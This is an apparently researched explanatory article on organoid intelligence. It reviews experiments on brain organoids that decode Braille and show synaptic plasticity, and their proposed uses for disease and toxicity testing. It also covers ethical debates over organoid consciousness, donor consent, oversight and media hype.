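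The team then counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second and fed the eight counts into a support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between categories from labelled examples. With a single organoid, the program identified the correct letter about 61% of the time, compared with 3.85% for random guessing. With three organoids on the same array, its accuracy was 59%, 62% and 67% using each organoid separately, and 83% using all 24 counts together.

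*Mini brain organoids 'reading' Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), the publisher's announcement, says that scientists are not sure why three organoids did better than one. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. A classifier can usually separate categories more easily when it has more numbers, and organoids with different wiring may preserve different parts of the signal. Giving one organoid each pattern three times would help separate these explanations, because it would also produce 24 counts, without the differences in wiring.

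At best, an organoid can make the information about a letter already in the stimulation easier to classify, so it should be compared with the same program working without an organoid. 张 (2026), in *三个人脑类器官协同“读懂”盲文字母*, a Chinese news report on the published study, says that the team made this comparison after adding noise to the Braille signals. The noise disrupted direct decoding more than decoding through the organoids. This is some evidence that the tissue helped, although a simple electronic filter might do the same.

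The noise test in the 2025 version is weaker evidence about the tissue, because the researchers altered the spike counts after the organoids had responded. They also altered four counts whether the system had one organoid or three. That is half of the eight counts from one organoid but only a sixth of the 24 from three, so the larger system was bound to have an advantage.

### The Johns Hopkins follow-up

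The OI group looked for the biological mechanisms of learning in its own experiments. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025), Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, including Smirnova, Hartung and Kagan, studied human organoids up to 14 weeks old.

They first looked at immediate early genes, which neurons switch on rapidly after activity and which help consolidate memories. The 2023 paper had set a target of 10–30% of neurons switching these genes on in response to an informative input. That share is typical of brain regions involved in memory, and it allows different groups of neurons to store different things. In a seizure, by contrast, neurons may switch the genes on everywhere.

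Activity of five of the six genes rose as the organoids matured, while the sixth was active from the start. The researchers then tried to trigger the genes with drugs. A potassium-channel blocker called 4-AP, which makes neurons more excitable, significantly raised the activity of two genes at 8 weeks and three at 13 weeks. Bicuculline, which blocks the inhibitory signal GABA, produced only a slight, statistically insignificant rise. This was disappointing because the 2023 paper had called a strong response to this kind of drug critical. Alam El Din and colleagues suggest that the organoids have too few GABA-releasing neurons for the effect to appear in a whole-tissue measurement. Each sample also pooled 30–40 organoids, so the researchers could not tell whether 10–30% of neurons had responded.

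In the drug tests, blocking NMDA receptors stopped the organoids' network bursts completely, although some individual firing continued. Blocking AMPA receptors, which carry most fast excitatory signals, only reduced the bursts. NMDA receptors let calcium into a neuron when glutamate arrives while the neuron is already active. They can therefore detect that two cells are active together, and many lasting changes in synapses depend on them.

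The group then tried to change the connections with theta-burst stimulation, a rhythm of short bursts that neuroscientists have long used to strengthen synapses. Each well of the array held four or five organoids. In each well, the researchers chose one neuron and used 32 electrodes along its body and axon to stimulate it. They gave four rounds 13 minutes apart, each with ten bursts of four pulses, for 160 pulses in all. They stimulated ten wells over two experiments.

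Seven of the ten wells responded within milliseconds, with more activity than in a well where drugs blocked glutamate receptors. The other three had low activity from the start and did not respond. In the seven that responded, the network became more densely connected just after each round. It also moved closer to "criticality" on one of three measures. At the critical point, each active neuron activates one other on average, so activity neither dies out nor keeps growing.

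One to three hours later, the networks as a whole showed no consistent change. The researchers then looked at individual neurons and found some whose firing rate kept rising or falling for three hours. They call these changes long-term potentiation and long-term depression. The table sums their counts across the seven responsive wells.

| Recording | Neurons | Firing rose | Firing fell | Share that changed |
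|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 3 wells | 517 | 14 | 13 | 5.2% |
| Second experiment, 4 wells | 220 | 2 | 22 | 10.9% |
| Control without stimulation | 40 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |

The published counts for two wells are inconsistent by ten neurons each, but this hardly affects the percentages. About 7% of neurons changed after stimulation, compared with 2.5% in the control, but the control had only 40 neurons. Even if 7% of neurons changed without stimulation, a sample of that size would contain at most one changed neuron about 23% of the time. Potentiation on its own was no more common after stimulation (2.2%) than in the control. The short-term response is therefore much better established than the long-term one, which needs to be tested against a larger unstimulated control.

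Even a strong long-term effect would not have been learning in the 2023 paper's sense. The organoids had no task and received no feedback, and the researchers did not test whether a particular pattern of stimulation came to produce a particular response. Synapses can change without storing anything useful. Learning requires the right synapses to change so that the network responds to a certain input in a new and lasting way. Plasticity makes this possible, which is why the study's title refers only to "building blocks".

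### Comparing patients' cells

Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues also want to use OI to study disease. More than 55 million people have dementia, and the researchers blame the repeated failure of Alzheimer's drugs partly on animal models that reproduce only some features of the illness. They propose to grow organoids from the cells of people with and without dementia, autism or schizophrenia and compare how the organoids learn. Drugs that improved learning in the patients' organoids would be candidates for treatment.

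So far researchers have mostly compared the cells in simpler ways. Cheng, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2025), in *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research*, review many such studies, several of which found that a treatment could reverse a defect. Neurons from autistic donors released less glutamate and fired less often. They also formed fewer synapses, which the growth factor IGF-1 helped to correct. In another study, support cells from autistic donors disrupted the development of neurons, and replacing those support cells with ones from other donors prevented this. Inhibitory neurons from people with schizophrenia formed fewer synapses with their neighbours, and the antioxidant N-acetylcysteine partly reversed this.

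These results show that patients' cells can still have measurable traits of a disorder when grown in a dish. But most of the results come from monolayers, and none comes from a test of learning. Cheng and colleagues point out that animals cannot reproduce symptoms such as delusions, guilt and hallucinations. Organoids cannot either, so researchers have to assume that a difference in synapses or firing is related to what the patient experiences.

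### Testing chemicals and drugs

Toxicity testing is a more immediate use. Regulators have laboratory tests for chemicals that might harm the developing brain, but according to the group's 2024 paper, none measures plasticity in human cells. Animal tests can cover learning, but they are expensive and take one to two years, and many chemicals have never been tested this way. Alam El Din, Shin and colleagues propose exposing organoids to a chemical and measuring whether it weakens their response to stimulation or reduces their improvement in a closed loop.

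This use requires a form of plasticity that researchers can measure reliably and that harmful substances disrupt, but the organoid does not have to learn a task. The 2025 experiments partly met this requirement, since drugs that block glutamate receptors reduced the response to stimulation. However, the three unresponsive wells would be a serious problem in a safety test, because researchers could not distinguish a well that never worked from one in which a chemical had prevented plasticity. The 2025 paper recommends setting a minimum level of activity that a well must reach before it is used in an experiment.

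The method is still under development. In April 2026, Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues discussed the "barriers and opportunities" for such tests in *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids*.

Drug developers are interested in the same measurements. *Long-Term Potentiation and Closed-Loop Learning in Paired Brain Organoids* (2025), by Rountree, Schmidt and colleagues, presents a system of embedded electrodes for recording from pairs of organoids. The researchers report both long-term potentiation and closed-loop learning, and want to use the system to find drugs for brain disorders. Two of them, Michael Moore and Lowry Curley, founded AxoSim, which licenses the Johns Hopkins organoid patent.

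### Why an organoid is a limited model of a patient

Memory in a living brain depends on several regions working together, especially the hippocampus and the cortex. Alam El Din and colleagues write that organoids combining these two regions would be essential for studying how learning and memory work. Tests on an organoid without a hippocampus could miss a drug's effect on memory, or show an effect that the rest of the brain would compensate for.

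Connections between regions also change how the tissue behaves. Osaki, Duenki and colleagues (2024), in *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids*, placed two organoids at either end of a narrow channel, and a bundle of axons joined them within two weeks. The connected pairs had more frequent and less regular bursts of activity than single organoids. They had more frequent bursts than pairs fused directly together, which had about the same number of neurons, so the extra activity came from the long connections, not the extra cells. After one session of stimulating the bundle with light, the researchers needed less stimulation to make the organoids follow the light's rhythm again.

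Osaki and colleagues note that faulty connections between brain regions contribute to autism, schizophrenia and epilepsy. A single organoid has no such connections, so researchers cannot use it to study what happens when they go wrong. Osaki's model connects two pieces of tissue, but both are similar cortical tissue, whereas a patient's symptoms may involve several different regions.

Age is another obstacle, particularly for studying dementia. Cheng and colleagues compare neural cells grown from iPSCs to cells in the cortex 8 to 24 weeks into development. Such immature cells are well suited to studying how autism begins, but Alzheimer's disease usually appears after decades of life. Even the five-year-old Harvard organoids had only reached stages resembling early childhood.

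Comparisons between patients would also need many donors, because a difference between one patient's organoids and one healthy person's could reflect the disease, an unrelated genetic difference, or ordinary variation between batches. The 2025 plasticity experiments used cells from a single donor.

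## What ethical questions does the work raise, and how was the paper received?

Making organoids better models of patients would also make it harder to rule out that an organoid feels something, and would involve more donors who may not know how their cells are being used. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues discussed both problems in 2023. Much of the criticism since then has been about the name they chose for the field, "organoid intelligence".

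### Pain, consciousness and "sentience"

Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues ask whether organoids could feel pain and, if so, whether they would suffer. They expect the question to become more pressing as organoids grow more complex, receive signals from outside and form simple memories.

Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues note that a human fetus at 12 weeks has about 3 billion cells in its developing cortex, at least 30,000 times as many as one of their organoids. The planned organoid of 10 million cells would reduce that ratio to 300. At the density of the present organoids, it would weigh about 6.5 milligrams, roughly a sixtieth of an adult mouse brain. But the group's organoids already have myelin at 10 weeks, whereas a fetus begins to make it after 20 weeks. They also think that training an organoid for much longer could change how it develops and possibly increase its cognitive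 abilities.

Neuroscientists have no agreed test for consciousness in brain organoids. One candidate is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex a brain's response is to a brief pulse of stimulation. In people, the index is higher during wakefulness than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues object that proposals to use it on organoids assume conscious experience where simple responsiveness could explain the result. The index is also hard to calibrate for organoids, because researchers cannot ask them what they experienced, as they can with people.

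Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues define human sentience in their glossary as a conscious awareness of stimuli, but for organoid intelligence (OI) they require only "basic responsiveness to sensory input", such as light or heat. Read literally, that definition would include a thermostat. An organoid could easily be sentient in this sense, but that would not be evidence about whether it can suffer. Most people understand "sentience" to mean a capacity for feeling, so the definition invites misunderstanding even though the paper states it openly.

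They also write that the programme "does not aim to recreate human consciousness", only functions related to learning, cognition and computing. An organoid might still have some simpler, animal-like experience that nobody intended. In *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova, Morales Pantoja and colleagues, 2023), the 43 signatories write that researchers must be alert to any form or aspect of consciousness in organoids and "mitigate and safeguard against this". They do not specify what to look for, or what a laboratory should do if it finds it.

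### The Greely dilemma

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works on the biosciences, described a dilemma that the OI paper names after him. Scientists study organoids because many experiments on living human brains would be unethical. The more an organoid resembles a human brain, the more useful it is, but the more it raises the ethical concerns that led scientists to use a substitute.

Smirnova and colleagues accept that OI researchers will "inevitably encounter" this dilemma. Their medical goals make it especially difficult, because to study how dementia destroys memory they need tissue that can remember, and memory is one of the abilities that might give an organoid moral standing.

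The dilemma is less severe if researchers can reproduce one function of the brain without the others. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford joined four organoids to model the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that when the team exposed the sensory neurons to the molecule that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the whole pathway. The bioethicist Alta Charo argues in Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this tissue does not suffer, because it lacks the circuitry that makes pain unpleasant.

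The same separation seems harder to make in OI. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, agrees that today's joined organoids are too simple to suffer, but told Zimmer that he would be more concerned about "memory, and a continuity of experience". A larger network might remember pain signals and dread their return. OI researchers want to give organoids memory and to build large arrays of them for computing, which Hyun thinks are the most likely to support consciousness.

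### Are organoids too simple to be conscious?

Greely isn't worried yet. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), he says that organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, "don't have the right architecture". Undark compares an organoid to a broom closet or a stairwell, and a brain to a skyscraper.

In November 2025, Greely and Pașca brought together about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar in California. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) gives more detailed reasons to think current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. They lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that seem essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless researchers transplant them into an animal, they also have no senses, no way to act and no body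 to regulate.

The same report notes that the largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, and that scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient. This weakens the argument from anatomy, because bees have no thalamus or cortex. If bees feel anything, feeling does not require mammalian wiring. The argument that organoids lack senses, behaviour and a body is more convincing, because bees have all three. But an OI system would give an organoid artificial inputs and outputs, which would partly weaken that argument too.

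Greely's confidence also has limits. He told Undark that 20 carefully chosen organoids joined together could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that scientists are fairly sure mice feel pain. Alysson Muotri, who co-wrote the OI paper, believes organoids may already be conscious in "their own way". Undark describes him as one of the few experts who think so.

Other ethicists argue for caution without making that claim. According to BioEdge, Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu want researchers to screen organoids for unexpected cognitive abilities and treat them accordingly. Where doubt remains, they think it may be right to overestimate an organoid's moral status, because underestimating it could cause suffering on a large scale, while overestimating it would limit some research.

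### The case against the name

Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, argue that such caution does more harm than its supporters admit. If researchers presume that organoids are or will become sentient, they may prompt regulation based on speculation and lose public trust. Nestor and Wilson cite Chile, which added protections for "neurorights" to its constitution after what they consider exaggerated claims about mind reading.

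Nestor and Wilson want scientists to drop the term "organoid intelligence". They accuse its supporters of what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle imagined a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Nestor and Wilson think people make a similar error when they treat organised electrical activity as a sign of sentience, because they put a disorganised network in the same class as a working brain.

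This is a good objection to inferring a mind from electrical waves. It applies less well to the 2023 paper, where Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues define sentience as responsiveness, while Nestor and Wilson define it in their conclusion as subjective experience. By the 2023 paper's definition, organoids could be sentient without experiencing anything. Yet the confusion supports Nestor and Wilson's practical point that the vocabulary misleads people. They recall that other scientists had already published a rebuke of Kagan's team for writing that neurons playing Pong "exhibit sentience".

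Other parts of their case are weaker. They say organoids have 100,000 to 200,000 neurons, but the largest have far more. They also cite Eroom's Law, the observation that the cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years, to suggest that biological systems scale badly. Drug costs depend on trials, regulation and competition from existing medicines, so they are poor evidence about computing. Nestor is chief scientific officer of Autica Bio, a company that works with brain organoids and would have to comply with any new rules.

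Researchers can monitor organoids without presuming that they are sentient. Participants at Asilomar suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking signs such as sustained rhythms, and using combinations of size, complexity and function to trigger an ethical review. They left the thresholds for later work. Choosing them will be difficult, because a rule based only on the number of neurons would not account for Greely's point about architecture.

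### Ethicists inside the project

Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues propose "embedded ethics", in which ethicists join the research team and examine problems as they arise. They argue that OI is unexplored and that a single review at the start would miss questions that appear only later. Ethicists who see experiments being planned can also raise concerns before the work is finished. Jeffrey Kahn, a co-author, co-chaired the neuroethics subcommittee for a strategic plan of the US government's BRAIN Initiative.

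The authors admit that this arrangement has no way to find out what the public values. They therefore want a three-way exchange in which researchers describe an application, ethicists analyse it, and members of the public with different moral views evaluate it. These participants would include people whom the work could particularly affect, such as neurodiversity advocates. The authors recognise that many objections may have nothing to do with pain. Evidence that an organoid cannot suffer will not change the mind of someone who believes that making human-like entities offends human dignity.

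Embedded ethicists may not be independent enough. They share colleagues, publications and often funding with the scientists they advise, and several of the OI paper's authors have commercial interests in organoids. Under the plan, the ethics team would "identify, discuss, and analyze" issues, which is an advisory role. The authors also hope public engagement will prevent "adverse public reactions" and maximise the field's impact, but an independent body would have to be willing to conclude that an adverse reaction was justified.

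Cortical Labs and its Swiss competitor FinalSpark also work with bioethicists, according to a news report in the medical journal JMIR (2026). Kagan of Cortical Labs co-wrote a set of regional recommendations, *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026). His technical knowledge is useful there, but he is helping to shape advice that could affect his own company.

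Outside review has its own weaknesses. According to the Asilomar Conference report, university committees react to one proposal at a time and cannot track the combined work of many laboratories. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. Embedded ethicists could notice problems earlier than either group, but someone outside the project would still need the authority to act on those problems.

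### What donors agreed to

Every organoid grown from iPSCs carries the genome of the person who donated the cells. In 2023, Smirnova and colleagues asked what an organoid might reveal about its donor, whether researchers who discover a health problem should tell the donor, and whether donors keep any rights after the donation. They also mentioned intellectual property.

The debate has since moved to whether donors agreed to this kind of research. Many researchers use established cell lines from donors who gave broad consent, which allows a wide range of future studies without telling donors about each one. Some donors may not know that their cells could become brain tissue. Greely told Undark that controversial research needs "something more than just a blanket consent", although he has not seen many complaints from donors so far.

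Computing complicates consent, because a donor who wanted to help medicine may feel differently about supplying parts for a machine. Asilomar participants thought that some donors might object to human-machine hybrids on religious or moral grounds. In a Japanese public survey, 36% of respondents declined to give broad consent when told that their cells might become brain organoids. According to the headline of *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids*, published in Nature in July 2026, those researchers have "neglected a major ethical issue". The issue is that tissue donors might not know that their cells are being used for biocomputers.

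Asking donors to approve every experiment would burden them and could stop useful work. The Asilomar participants did not agree on a solution. Adding a separate question about computing to the consent form would be a modest compromise for new donors, but it would not cover existing cell lines. Those matter a great deal because one donor can supply the cells for a whole line of research, as in the Johns Hopkins plasticity experiments.

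### Who would regulate the research?

American rules cover stem-cell research in general, and animal-welfare rules apply once researchers transplant an organoid into an animal. Greely points out that no rules address the particular questions organoids raise. An oversight body makes a laboratory justify causing pain to a mouse, but none would ask about pain in a network of organoids the size of a mouse's brain.

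In a 2025 article in Science, Pașca, Greely and 15 co-authors called for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field, according to Stanford University's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*. Participants at the Asilomar meeting, held within days of the article, agreed that the field needs continuing monitoring, better public communication and guidance that anticipates problems, but they did not choose an organisation to provide them.

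In Britain, Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) made nine recommendations in May 2026, the first of which was that the government explore statutory regulation of emerging biotechnologies. The council also wants research institutions and biobanks to update their consent policies and tell donors that their samples might be used in neural organoids, as Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* explains. In October the council announced that it would lead an alliance to write best-practice guidance, according to its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Such guidance can be ready sooner than a law, but laboratories and companies would not have to follow it.

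### How the paper was launched and reported

Frontiers published the OI paper on 28 February 2023 as the centre of an "article hub", together with the Baltimore Declaration and invited commentary. Gary Miller, one of the paper's two reviewers, wrote a commentary titled *Organoid intelligence: smarter than the average cell culture* (2023), which the journal accepted on 6 February, a day before it accepted the paper. Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, wrote an editorial, *Brain organoids: are they for real?* (2023), which the OI paper's editor, Arti Ahluwalia, reviewed. These commentaries were part of the launch, so they are not evidence of how independent scientists received the proposal.

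The publisher promoted the work more confidently than the authors had described it. *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells* (Hollender, 2023), by a Frontiers science writer, calls OI a "revolutionary path" and quotes the authors as saying that the field "promises unprecedented advances" in speed, processing power, data efficiency and storage. In the paper, they wrote of "the potential for unprecedented advances" and added almost at once that most biocomputing research "remains in its infancy". Readers of the publicity could easily miss how early the work was. The authors were enthusiastic too, however, and wrote in their conclusion that they were aiming for "a revolution in biological computing".

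Her headline was accurate, because the scientists did have a plan. The trade publication Fierce Biotech was similarly careful, writing in the full headline of *Neuron, meet silicon* that scientists "outline a plan". The story opened with a comparison to a science-fiction novel that ends in a dire warning, but then discussed the possible benefits for brain disease.

Team Consulting's *Brain in a dish* (2024) lists Forbes, the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal, the BBC and CNN among the outlets that covered the paper. Frontiers held an online event in June 2023, at which the researchers discussed the technology and its ethics. The Baltimore Declaration, a one-page call to action, had drawn about 11,800 views, 2,700 downloads and 23 citations by April 2026, but these figures do not measure the main paper's influence.

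### Fears of a backlash

By late 2025, some leading organoid scientists thought the attention was becoming harmful. Megan Molteni reported from the Asilomar meeting for the health news site STAT on 17 November. STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025), which summarises her article, reports that scientists at the meeting feared a backlash, both from the phrase "organoid intelligence" and from what biocomputing companies were claiming. The field's pioneers had developed organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders, and they worried that talk of thinking machines would damage that work.

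A few days before the meeting, Pașca had pointed to start-ups with organoid computers and told Zimmer, "Attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous." One of these start-ups, Biological Black Box, says it is building "a new computing life form". Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the attempt to match silicon AI with organoids "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and may not be flexible enough for general computing. Feng Guo, who led the Brainoware work, regards the fact that organoids die as a typical engineering problem, which addresses a practical worry but not Zador's objection.

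Besides journalists, the Asilomar participants blamed researchers for overselling results to win funding and university press offices for favouring dramatic possibilities. They suggested that journals adopt guidelines for accurate press releases and that they correct misleading coverage. Following these suggestions would have been awkward for Frontiers in 2023, since it was promoting a field it had sponsored.

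Funding has grown alongside the publicity. STAT's *What would 'organoid intelligence' look like?* (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have invested millions of dollars in organoid biocomputing, although many scientists are sceptical. Nestor and Wilson observe that a new term can attract grants and investors, but they do not claim that this was why the authors coined OI.

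In the same newsletter, the OI researchers reject the Frankenstein comparison and say they mainly want to understand how the brain works and how it reacts to drugs, toxins and mutations. STAT ran the item under the quotation "We're not trying to create a mind in a dish". But the 2023 paper's subtitle includes the term "intelligence-in-a-dish", which its glossary defines as using cell models to perform computer functions and test substances. Readers who don't reach the glossary have little reason to guess that the term means something so modest.
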